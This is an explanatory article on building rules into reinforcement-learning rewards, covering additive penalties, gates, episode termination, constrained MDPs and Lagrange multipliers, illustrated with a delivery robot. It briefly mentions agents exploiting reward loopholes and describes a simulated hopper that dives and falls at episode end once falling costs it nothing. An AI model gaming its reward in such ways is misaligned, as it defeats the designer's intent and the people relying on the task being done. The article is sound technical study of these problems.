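# Soft penalties and episode-ending constraints in reward functions

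## Rewards, penalties and episodes that end early

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher numbers. A designer writes the reward function that produces these numbers, and often wants it to get the agent to do a task while following some rule. A soft penalty lowers the reward when the agent breaks the rule but lets the attempt continue. A hard terminal constraint ends the attempt at the violation, so the agent loses any reward it would still have collected.

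Designers can also fold the rule into one large reward and tune the weights until the behaviour looks right. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, a paper on four-legged robots, object that such rewards have a dozen terms and take a lot of work to tune. They argue that a limit on joint torque has a clear physical meaning and should not depend on a search over weights. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, list common pitfalls in reward design, including rewards that come too rarely to learn from and loopholes that let an agent score highly without doing what the designer meant.

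### The basic terms

A delivery robot carries parcels along busy pavements. At each time step, its *state* consists of its position, its speed and the people nearby. It picks an *action*, which is a change of steering or speed. Its *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In current systems, a neural network with adjustable parameters θ computes these probabilities. The robot receives a *reward* after each action, earning up to 1 point a step for progress towards the address. An *episode* is one trip, which starts at the depot and lasts at most 100 steps.

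The robot must stay under a speed limit, which it can exceed by a little or by a lot. It must also never strike a person, and any strike breaks that rule completely.

The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{100} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point earned fifty steps from now is worth about 0.6 of a point now, and a perfect trip has a return of about 63. With γ = 1, later rewards are not discounted, so a perfect trip has a return of 100. The robot's figures below all use γ = 1, which simplifies the arithmetic and is the usual setting for language models.

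An episode can stop before step 100. To use the same formula for short and long episodes, theorists add an *absorbing state*, where every action leads back to the same state and every reward is zero. An episode that ends after 40 steps then has 40 ordinary rewards followed by 60 zeros. If the robot would have earned one point on each of those 60 steps, its *forfeited return* is 60, even without an explicit penalty.

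To end an episode in this sense, the learning algorithm only has to stop counting reward after the violation. The simulator need not put the robot back at its starting position, as Chane-Sane and colleagues point out.

### How scores change behaviour

Many current systems learn by a *policy-gradient* method. The agent makes some attempts, and the algorithm then shifts the parameters so that actions from good attempts become more likely and actions from bad attempts less likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, reduces the update to a product of two things. With the advantage as the score, it reads:

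$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient on the right makes action a_t more likely. The size of A_t sets how far to move them, and a negative A_t reverses the direction.

The raw return can be used as that number, but it works poorly. If every trip of the robot scores between 40 and 80, every action it took gets a positive push, and only the differences in size between the pushes carry any information. So the algorithm subtracts a *baseline*, a typical score for that situation. The result is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the action or attempt scored than the baseline. Attempts above the baseline become more likely and those below it less likely. A baseline that does not depend on the action cuts the noise considerably without changing the average direction of the update.

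Some algorithms train a second network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a language model for mathematics, introduced a cheaper way called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question many times (64 times in that work), and the group's own mean score is the baseline. The algorithm then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

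$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In this formula r_i is the score of the whole attempt i, and G is the number of attempts in the group.

Suppose the robot makes four trips from the same start and scores 80, 60, 60 and 40. The mean is 60 and the standard deviation is about 14.1, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Suppose also that the 80-point trip was fast because the robot broke the speed limit, and the designer deducts 30 points. The scores become 50, 60, 60 and 40, and the advantages become −0.30, +0.90, +0.90 and −1.51. The speeding trip still made the most progress, but the update now makes it less likely.

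Advantages depend only on differences between scores within the group. Subtracting 100 points from all four of the original trips gives −20, −40, −40 and −60 but leaves the advantages unchanged. The trip at −20 becomes more likely even though its score is negative, so zero is not a special value when designers subtract penalties. Halving every score also leaves the advantages unchanged, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. But multiplying every score by zero makes the scores equal, and the agent learns nothing from a group of equal scores. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), a variant for instructions with several requirements, starts from a version of the formula that adds a small constant to the standard deviation, so equal scores give advantages of zero instead of an undefined 0/0.

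Adding the same constant to every episode's total reward doesn't change which behavior scores best, but adding a constant to every step can, because episodes may differ in length. A bonus of 1 per step adds 100 points to a full 100-step trip but only 40 to a trip that ends after 40 steps, so the agent loses more by ending early.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation at all. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, a single correct answer among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, while four correct answers among eight get 1 each. The division thus gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Lambert reports that in 2025 Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division for this reason. He adds that dropping it has a drawback, since a question with only one or two correct answers may be the hard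 case from which the model has most to learn.

### One rule in four forms

The size of the violation at step t is c_t, which is 0 when the robot obeys the rule. The designer can put the rule into the score in four ways.

An *additive penalty* subtracts a cost. The weight λ is the price of one unit of violation:

$$r'_t = r_t - \lambda c_t$$

A *penalty factor* multiplies the reward by a number p_t, which is 1 when the robot obeys and smaller when it does not. The smallest value the designer allows is the *floor*, f:

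$$r'_t = p_t\, r_t, \qquad f \le p_t \le 1$$

A *gate* is a penalty factor with only two values, so that a violation cancels the whole reward:

$$r'_t = p_t\, r_t, \qquad p_t \in \{0, 1\}$$

Both kinds of factor can act on each step's reward, as written here, or on a single score for the whole attempt.

A *termination* leaves the rewards alone until the step τ at which the violation happens, and then moves the agent to the absorbing state. On the way the designer may add a one-off reward r_e, usually zero or negative:

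$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t + \gamma^{\,\tau-1} r_e$$

The forms give very different scores to the same behaviour. Suppose the robot makes full progress on all 100 steps but exceeds the speed limit on steps 41 to 50, each of which counts as one violation.

| Form of the speed rule | Return of the trip |
|---|---|
| No rule | 100 |
| Additive penalty, λ = 0.5 | 95 |
| Penalty factor of 0.5 on each speeding step | 95 |
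| Gate on each speeding step | 90 |
| Gate on the whole trip | 0 |
| Termination at the first violation, r_e = 0 | 40 |

The additive penalty and the penalty factor give the same result here only because the robot was earning a full point on every step. If it earns 0.2 on a speeding step, the additive penalty lowers that step's reward to −0.3 and the factor lowers it to 0.1. If it speeds in the wrong direction and earns nothing, the factor has no effect, while the additive penalty still subtracts half a point.

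Designers often combine these forms. *CaRL* (2025) trains driving policies in simulation. Its reward at each step is the percentage of the route the car completes in that step, multiplied by a product of penalty factors, minus a terminal penalty T. Six events end the episode: a collision, leaving the drivable area, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and moving no faster than 0.1 metres per second for more than 90 seconds. T is 1.0 for collisions and red lights. It is zero for the other four, so the car loses only the rewards it could have earned in the rest of the episode.

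The same measured quantity can also have both a soft and a hard limit. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulator in which each quantity has a soft range inside a hard one. Leaving the hard range ends the episode. This imitates real plants, where operators remove an agent that breaks certain limits. A delivery robot could similarly receive a penalty for every time step above walking pace, and its trip could end if it reached twice that speed.

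### What "hard", "soft" and "terminal" mean

Authors use the words "hard" and "soft" differently. *HASARD* (2025) is a set of game-like test environments with soft and hard versions of the same safety rules. In the hard version, touching lava kills the agent and ends the episode. But in a task about carrying weapons, the hard version makes an overloaded agent drop everything and start collecting again, and the episode continues. In the soft version, the overload only slows the agent down. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of catching tumbling objects in space, defines the terms by probability. A constraint is hard if the worst violation is certain to end the episode, and soft if the chance stays below one. This kind of soft constraint is a *graded termination*, which differs from a soft penalty because a soft penalty never ends the episode.

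"Terminal constraint" is the term most likely to mislead readers who come from control engineering. In optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system while minimizing a chosen quantity, it means a condition on the final state, such as a spacecraft arriving at a given position. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way, and uses "state constraint" for a condition that must hold at every step, such as avoiding collisions. Its episodes end when the agent *meets* the terminal constraint, violates a state constraint, or runs out of time. In discussions of reward functions, a hard terminal constraint is a rule whose violation ends the episode, which Ni and colleagues would call a state constraint.

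### Counting the cost separately

All four forms mix the rule into a single score. The *constrained Markov decision process* keeps two accounts instead, one for reward and one for cost, and sets a limit on the cost. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, who credit the idea to Altman, write it for an episode of H steps as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\right] \le C$$

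The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over episodes. The designer now sets C, the amount of violation to tolerate, instead of guessing how large the penalty for a violation should be. With C = 5, the delivery robot may exceed the speed limit on an average of five steps per trip. For hitting people, C is zero. Sun and colleagues call problems like the speed limit budget tasks and problems like hitting people binary tasks. One of their test problems has a budget of 0.1, so the agent may run into a bomb in one game out of ten on average.

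A limit on an average allows large violations in some episodes if there are few or none in the others. For example, a robot that speeds for fifty steps on one trip in ten and stays within the speed limit on the other nine meets C = 5 exactly. The spacecraft study avoids this by checking each step separately, so an agent cannot offset a hard impact with gentle behaviour elsewhere in the episode.

A constrained problem can sometimes be converted into one whose episodes end early. Sun and colleagues do this for problems with deterministic dynamics by ending the episode as soon as the accumulated cost exceeds the limit C. They prove that, if the reward on ending is low enough, the best policy for the new problem is also the best for the constrained one.

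### Obedience after training

That proof applies to the best possible policy, which training only approximates. The absorbing state also exists only in the training algorithm, where it makes colliding less rewarding than avoiding a collision. Once the robot is on the street, nothing in the finished policy forces it to stop. An emergency stop triggered by contact would act only after the robot had hit someone. And if every training trip ended at the first violation, the robot has had no practice in what to do after one.

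Chane-Sane and colleagues trained walking policies for a four-legged robot with graded terminations, then measured how often the motors still exceeded their torque limits on flat ground in simulation. At least one joint was over its limit 0.5% of the time, against 8% for a competing method that builds the constraints into the learning algorithm. At 50 decisions a second, the rate at which the policy runs on the real robot, 0.5% is still about one violation every four seconds. The torque limit was among the constraints they enforced gently, capping the chance of termination at a quarter, so the figure does not show how often the motors would exceed a strictly enforced limit.

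## Additive penalties and how large they must be

An additive penalty subtracts from the reward when an agent breaks a rule. An agent that maximises its return will still break the rule whenever doing so adds more to the return than the penalty subtracts. The *break-even point* is the penalty at which the two amounts are equal.

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a crowded stretch of pavement with a lower speed limit. Within the limit it earns 0.6 points a step, and above the limit it earns 1. Speeding gains 0.4 points a step, so a penalty of λ = 0.3 leaves it profitable and λ = 0.5 does not. But the designer has to compare whole returns, because a violation can pay off later. If one step of speeding gets the robot across a road before the light changes, and so saves ten steps of waiting, it gains about 6 points, and a penalty of 0.5 will not prevent it. In general, with γ = 1, the best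 policy breaks the rule when

$$G_{\text{break}} - G_{\text{obey}} > \lambda \sum_t c_t$$

where both returns leave out the penalty.

The effect of a penalty also depends on how the designer measures a violation. If every speeding step counts as one violation, a robot that is already over the limit incurs no extra penalty for going faster. If the penalty grows with the excess speed, the robot accelerates only until going any faster would add more penalty than reward. Suppose that going x km/h over the limit gains 0.4x − 0.1x² points a step, and that the penalty weight λ is 0.2 per km/h. The robot then maximizes its net reward by going 1 km/h over the limit. A weight of 0.4 or more stops the speeding.

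Many violations are a matter of chance. Squeezing past a pedestrian might save the robot 2 points and carry a 1% risk of striking them. The robot weighs the penalty by that risk, so a strike has to cost more than 200 points before waiting becomes the better choice. Even at 200, the robot will still take any gap that saves 2 points at a risk below 1%. (A detector that misses some violations lowers the price in the same way.)

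### When a finite penalty makes failure unprofitable

The break-even point for a disaster is hard to guess, since the agent may collect reward for some time between its mistake and the disaster. For example, a robot going too fast down a ramp may become unable to stop before it hits anyone. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study this case for systems without randomness. They define the *viability kernel* as the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever; from any other state, it will eventually fail whatever it does.

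They prove that some finite penalty on failure always makes the optimal policy safe, provided there is an upper limit N on the number of steps between leaving the viability kernel and failing. Any one-off penalty above the following threshold is enough:

$$P^{*} = \frac{1}{\gamma^{N}}\left[R_{\text{doomed}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

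R_doomed is the highest reward per step the agent can earn once failure is unavoidable. R_out is the highest reward for an action that leads out of the kernel or is taken outside it, and R_in is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the agent inside. V_min is the best safe return available from the worst starting point in the kernel. The first term in the bracket is therefore the most a doomed agent can still collect, and the last is the least return available to an agent that stays in the kernel.

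Increasing the penalty beyond the threshold does not change the optimal policy. That policy never fails, so its return is the same whether the penalty for failure is 200 points or 2 million.

The factor 1/γ^N raises the threshold most. A discounting agent gives little weight to a penalty far in the future, so the designer has to make the penalty larger. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. It loses a point per unit of time on the shelf, gains a point per unit of time while falling, and can stop losing points by driving to the far end. If crossing the shelf takes five units of time and the agent discounts the future on a time scale of one unit, their formula gives a threshold of 4.4 for a fall lasting one unit and 39 for a fall lasting three. Discounting less lowers the threshold only up to a point in this example, because the agent then also gives more weight to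 the points it will lose crossing the shelf.

The required penalty also depends on the task rewards. In a second example, a simplified satellite must hold a certain orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the reward is 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero is sufficient, because a failing satellite collects no reward before it fails. Designers usually prefer rewards that give more frequent guidance. When Massiani and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 for being at about the right height, whatever the speed, a satellite speeding through that zone towards failure also collected reward, and the penalty had to reach 111. When they subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, the penalty had to reach 136, because some safe states now had very low returns.

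Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, reach a simpler bound by charging the agent at every step after the failure, for ever, instead of once. Call this charge K. An agent that makes a fatal mistake can earn at most r_max on each of the next N steps and then pays K on every step that follows. An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min on every step. Safety is the better choice if

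$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{N}) - K\gamma^{N}}{1-\gamma} < \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}
\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad
K > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{N}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound gives these figures:

| Discount factor γ | Steps to failure N | Charge per step K | Equivalent one-off penalty, K/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
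| 0.9 | 100 | about 37,600 | about 376,000 |

For the first row, Massiani and colleagues' formula gives a one-off penalty of about 13, so the two results agree fairly well. The last row shows the effect of heavy discounting. At γ = 0.9, a point 100 steps away is worth less than 0.00003 of a point now.

Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend that, if one doomed state leads to another, the designer penalise the earlier one. If the designer can detect that the robot is approaching a person too fast to brake in time, the penalty should apply at that point, which reduces N to almost zero.

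Both proofs assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to chance outcomes, in which the agent should prefer actions whose risk of failure is below some level p. Their condition on the penalty can hold only if qγ^N is larger than p, where q is the probability that a dangerous action leads to failure within N steps. But they also note that q cannot exceed p, so with rewards between 0 and 1 no penalty meets the condition. As the pedestrian example shows, a general guarantee is hard to get because a penalty only sets how much reward makes up for a given risk, so the agent can still choose an action slightly above the permitted risk if the reward is high enough.

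Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, do allow for chance, by asking for a policy that makes the probability of an unsafe ending as small as possible. They consider tasks without discounting in which the agent has to reach a goal, and in which both the goal and the unsafe states end the episode. Their *Minmax penalty* is the reward to give at an unsafe ending:

$$\bar R = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{\text{diameter}}{\text{controllability}}\right\}$$

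The *diameter* is the longest average time to finish among all policies that eventually finish. The *controllability* measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of a safe ending. It is 1 when nothing is random and 0 when the choices make no difference.

The paper's example is a *chain walk* with four states, where every step gives a reward of −1. From the start, one action leads straight to an unsafe state and the other leads to the goal in two steps. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the agent does best to go there, because that ends the episode a step sooner. Going to the goal is better only if entering the unsafe state gives less than −2. The formula gives the same threshold, since rewards run from −1 to 0, the diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1. As the moves become more random, controllability falls towards zero and the required penalty grows without limit.

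The Minmax penalty, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues call the smallest penalty that works, is the smallest in the chain walk, but other tasks need less. An agent one step from a goal worth 10 points and one step from a hazard worth nothing will choose the goal without any penalty, but the formula gives a penalty of 10. The Minmax penalty is better described as a safe choice for a designer who knows the range of the rewards but not how they are arranged.

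### Why learning punishes excess

The theorems imply that any penalty above the threshold works as well as any other, but only for an agent that already knows the exact value of every state. A real agent has to estimate those values from attempts, and a large penalty, such as a billion, interferes with that.

In the previous section, the robot's four trips scored 80, 60, 60 and 40. The 80-point trip had an advantage of +1.41 and the 60-point trips had 0, so the update clearly favoured the faster trip. If the robot strikes someone on the fourth trip and the designer deducts 1,000 points, the scores become 80, 60, 60 and −960, and the advantages become +0.61, +0.56, +0.56 and −1.73. The robot learns from this group that strikes are bad, but almost nothing about which of the other trips was best. With a deduction of 100 points, the advantages are +0.81, +0.45, +0.45 and −1.71. The update discourages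 the strike nearly as strongly as before and still clearly favours the faster trip over the other two.

Neural networks cause a further difficulty. In the proof by Massiani and colleagues, a low value outside the viability kernel does not affect the values inside it. But a network computes all the values with the same parameters, so a huge penalty at the edge of a kerb can also lower its estimate for the safe pavement beside it. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for an agent that uses a network, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

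In experiments by two groups, larger penalties reduced violations but slowed learning. Thomas and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk and run without falling over or, in one case, without touching the ground with their heads. Their algorithm learns a model of the robot's movements, uses it to predict ten steps ahead, and sets the penalty K from the rewards it has seen so far. It earned as much reward as several other safe learning methods, or more, with a fraction of the violations. When Thomas and colleagues fixed K by hand at different values, higher values led to fewer violations during training but slower progress on the task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties between 0 and 5 in a small grid world with a lava pool, where a quarter of the agent's moves were replaced by random ones. Agents trained with small penalties walked into the lava, while large penalties lengthened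 training.

Performance can also collapse suddenly when a penalty is too large. SafeLife is a set of grid puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which an agent changes patterns of living cells and should leave bystander patterns alone. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an undated report hosted by Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking training runs, describes an experiment that varied the weight λ of a penalty for side effects on bystander patterns. In the task of removing patterns, the exact weight made little difference as long as it was small. Performance collapsed above about 0.35, but side effects fell almost to zero only at slightly higher weights, where the agent had given up on the task. For a range of weights in between, the agent performed poorly and still caused side effects.

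Results were no better on the other two tasks in the sweep. In pattern creation, agents got either fairly high rewards or few side effects, and every agent's combined score was negative, below the zero it would have scored by doing nothing. In navigation, agents could walk through fragile patterns or through robust ones that recover from a disturbance. Larger penalties reduced the damage somewhat, but no agent reliably chose the robust route at any penalty weight. A larger penalty cannot make an agent avoid fragile patterns if the agent has not learned to tell them from robust ones.

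The 0.35 figure applies only to that task, because doubling all the rewards also doubles the break-even point. Suitable weights can vary widely between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. For each environment, it recorded the largest weight up to which agents kept at least 75% of the return they earned without a penalty. That weight was 1 in a simple navigation task called DarkRoom, 10 in two other environments and 30 in the remaining two.

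### Budgets that no fixed price can hold

Some rules permit limited violations. The robot's speed limit had a budget of C = 5 speeding steps per trip. If every speeding step gains 0.4 points, the robot speeds wherever it can when the weight is below 0.4 and never speeds when the weight is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4 it is indifferent and might speed on no steps or on all of them, so no weight gives it a reason to speed on exactly five.

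Massiani and colleagues prove the point with a system of two states, one safe and one failed. The agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or fail and earn 1 point. The discount factor is 0.1, and the designer allows a discounted risk of 0.01, which works out as a 10% chance of failing. The best permitted policy therefore fails with probability 0.1. The penalty arrives one step after the reward and so counts for only a tenth as much, which puts the break-even point at 10. If θ is the probability of failing and P the penalty, the agent maximises

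$$0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1P)$$

When P is below 10, the best policy is to fail every time, and when P is above 10, it is never to fail. When P = 10, the expression is zero for every θ, so all policies are equally good and nothing steers training towards the desired one.

The difficulty goes away when violations differ enough in how many points they gain. If speeding saves 2 points at a few crossings and 0.1 elsewhere, a weight of 0.5 makes the robot speed only at those crossings, and the designer can adjust the weight until the total is five. However, the weight has to change when the route does.

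In other problems no adjustment helps. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a patrol that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as it can at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing at random between the two available moves at each step solves the problem exactly. But suppose the designer gives a fixed reward for each step in each place. If either region has a higher reward than the base, the patrol settles permanently in the region with the higher reward. If the base has the highest reward, the patrol returns there after every visit to a region and spends half its time there, so at least one region gets a quarter of its time or less. If all three rewards are equal, the patrol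 earns the same total whatever it does.

A designer can often repair this by letting the agent see how much of the budget is left. If a robot's state records that it has already sped on five steps, the designer can penalize the sixth and not the first five, treating overspending like any other failure. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) takes this approach, adding the cost so far to the state and reducing the reward when the agent exceeds its limit. *Saute RL* (2022) also tracks the budget in the state. On a task in which a simulated car drives past hazards to a goal, its agents had an average cost of 0.22. Two methods that adjust a penalty weight during training had average costs of about 14 and 17, with only slightly higher task scores (2.91 against 2.81). A third, which focuses on the worst episodes instead of the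 average one, had a cost of 1.02 but a task score of 2.72.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) points out that the method used in this line of work, in its pure form, sets the reward to minus infinity once the budget is gone. The paper uses a bounded penalty instead, which makes it possible to prove limits on both the lost reward and the amount of violation.

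### Letting the algorithm set the price

A designer who has set a limit C can let the training algorithm adjust λ to meet it. The adjustable weight is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the average cost per episode, J, with the limit:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_k - C)\bigr)$$

The penalty weight λ rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays under. The step size η determines how fast λ changes. Between updates, the agent trains on the ordinary penalised reward with the current λ.

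For a rule that allows no violations, such as the one against striking people, C is zero and J can never be negative, so the penalty per violation can never fall. It rises as long as strikes happen, and if some strikes are unavoidable, it never stops rising.

With a positive budget, the penalty λ tends to overshoot. Suppose C = 5, η = 0.01, the break-even point is 0.4, and the robot starts out speeding on 45 steps per trip. The first update raises λ from 0 to 0.4. The policy changes only gradually, so in the next batches the robot speeds on 35 steps, then 20, then 5, and λ climbs to 0.70 and then 0.85. The robot is now on budget, but λ is more than twice the break-even point, so the robot keeps slowing down until it stops speeding altogether. From there λ falls by only 0.05 per update and takes nine updates to return to 0.4. Once it drops below that, the robot begins to speed again.

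Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The multiplier is a running total of past overspending, and engineers know that a controller which reacts only to such a total, an *integral* controller, is prone to swing back and forth. They saw swings or slow overshoots in most of the environments they tried from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. Their remedy adds two terms:

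$$\lambda_k = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\bigr)$$

Δ is the amount by which the cost currently exceeds the limit, I is the running total of that excess, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost. In the robot's case, the first term would shrink as soon as the speeding did, even if the running total was still high. The last term would raise the penalty weight λ while the cost was still climbing towards the limit. On a task with a four-legged robot, the first term removed most of the swings. A larger step size also damped them, but it made λ jump between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Stooke and colleagues also divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, so that a high λ does not cause violent changes to the policy.

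Later results are mixed. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between this method and the ordinary multiplier, even after much tuning, and neither version converged on a robot-arm task. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) found that performance on eight safety tasks was highly sensitive to the multiplier's value. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) still criticizes both older methods for oscillating and breaking their limits. It introduces a controller that estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them, and reports up to 74% fewer violations in simulation. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* traces the instability to the shape of the objective, which has many hills and valleys rather than the single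 bowl that would suit the theory.

Keeping the multipliers steady would not solve the patrol problem, because no fixed values work for it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an agent whose multipliers keep changing can meet its limits over time and earn close to the best possible reward, even though no single policy it uses along the way solves the problem. This guarantee is lost if the updates stop and the agent keeps its latest policy. They therefore train a policy that takes the current multipliers as an input, and keep updating the multipliers after training. Their patrolling agent would stay in one region until the penalty for neglecting the other had risen enough to make it move.

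### Penalties or explicit constraints

Researchers disagree about which of these tools should be the default. Nangue Tasse and colleagues think a well-chosen reward is enough. They appeal to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *reward hypothesis*, the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number. They also argue that a separate cost function can be as hard to specify as the reward, and that the limits researchers usually set on it allow frequent violations.

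They support this with an algorithm that needs no hand-set penalty. It tracks the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty for unsafe states. They tested it on a hard version of a Safety Gym task in which any collision ends the episode. Two methods with explicit constraints, both with a cost limit of zero, still crashed fairly often. The agents with the learned penalty crashed far less, though they also earned less reward. The method applies only to violations that end the episode, and it treats them all as equally bad, so in their example it does not distinguish breaking a vase from hitting a baby.

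The first argument for constraints is that they reduce the work of tuning, which Chane-Sane and colleagues also complained of. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking policies for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot. They say that balancing the reward terms for such policies can take months. They turned most of the terms into limits, leaving three reward terms, and needed to change the weight of only one. An engineer can read a joint-angle limit from the robot's description file, and such a limit carries over to a different robot more easily than a weight does.

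Kim and colleagues use a *logarithmic barrier*, a penalty that is mild well inside the limit and rises steeply close to it. They avoid Lagrange multipliers, which they regard as sensitive to their settings and often unstable. Since a barrier works only when the policy is already within the limit, the algorithm adapts the limits to what the current policy can manage and guides it towards the real ones. The agent still receives this explicit constraint as a penalty, but the designer specifies the limit and the algorithm works out how large the penalty is.

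Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the broadest case against fixed penalties in *Position*, which covers deep learning in general. They show that in some problems no weight gives the right answer. In one example, the goal is to minimize cos x, with x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit. A weight below 1 on sin x leads to the largest possible violation, and a weight above 1 pushes sin x to 0, which uses none of the allowance. The ordinary multiplier fails here too, because it does not converge. A damped multiplier, similar to that of Stooke and colleagues, finds the right answer at every limit they tried.

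Ramirez and colleagues' second argument is that fixed penalty weights take more effort to tune. They needed seven complete training runs to find an acceptable weight for a network with half its connections switched off, whereas a multiplier can do this in one. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried twenty penalty weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same twenty numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, fifteen did. The multiplier also reached 84% accuracy at the target, against 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to it. They concede that a finer search might have found a weight that worked. These were classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to explore to gather its own data, so the multiplier probably performed better than it would in reinforcement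 learning.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend a penalty rather than a constraint for a preference with no clear threshold. They also acknowledge that multipliers can oscillate or diverge, and that a limit met in training may not hold afterwards. Their main disagreement with Nangue Tasse and colleagues is over rules that allow no violations. For these rules, theory supports penalties more than Ramirez and colleagues' examples suggest, since a large enough penalty provably works when nothing is random and the agent finds the optimal policy. But a designer seldom knows how large the penalty must be, and the proof does not apply to neural networks.

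Their third argument is that a limit is a public statement others can check, whereas engineers adjust weights all the time. This applies even if the optimisation is perfect. If the robot's designer lowers the penalty for a strike from 200 points to 100, the robot will accept twice the risk of hitting someone for the same 2-point shortcut, but the change will look like routine tuning. Raising the permitted number of strikes per trip from zero to 0.01 would be much harder to overlook.

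## Ending the episode as the sanction

A designer who ends the episode at a violation has no penalty weight to tune. The agent forfeits the reward it would still have earned, so the size of the penalty depends on when the violation happens. A delivery robot that earns 1 point a step on a 100-step trip loses 90 points if a collision ends the trip after step 10, but only 5 if the collision comes after step 95.

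Losing the rest of the episode's reward can be too small a penalty. In the previous section, squeezing past a pedestrian saved the robot 2 points at a 1% risk of a strike, so only a penalty above 200 points would deter it. Termination alone can't, because the robot has at most 100 points to lose, and a 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 1 point. If squeezing past saves only 0.5 points, the robot waits during the first half of the trip, when it still has more than 50 points to earn, and squeezes past during the second half.

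The sanction also grows as the robot improves. A beginner that earns 0.1 points a step loses only 9 points if the episode ends after step 10, so termination deters the robot least at the start of training, when it makes the most mistakes. Discounting weakens the sanction further, because at γ = 0.9 earning one point on every future step is worth at most 10 points now, however long the episode is.

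*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that stopped avoiding termination when it had no future reward left to lose. The agent controlled Hopper, a simulated hopping robot whose episode ends if it falls, and could see how many steps remained. It hopped efficiently for most of its 300 steps, then dived forward and fell at the end, because the dive gained distance and the fall lost it no future reward.

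In another of their tasks, a car in a queue has to reach an exit nine slots away, for a single reward of 1 point. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time, but 10% of the time it causes a collision that ends the episode. One slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better, because it succeeds 80% of the time, against 50% for staying in the queue. With two steps left, it is better to stay in the queue first and overtake only if that fails, which succeeds 90% of the time, against 88% for overtaking at once. Agents that observed the remaining time learned to adjust their risks this way.

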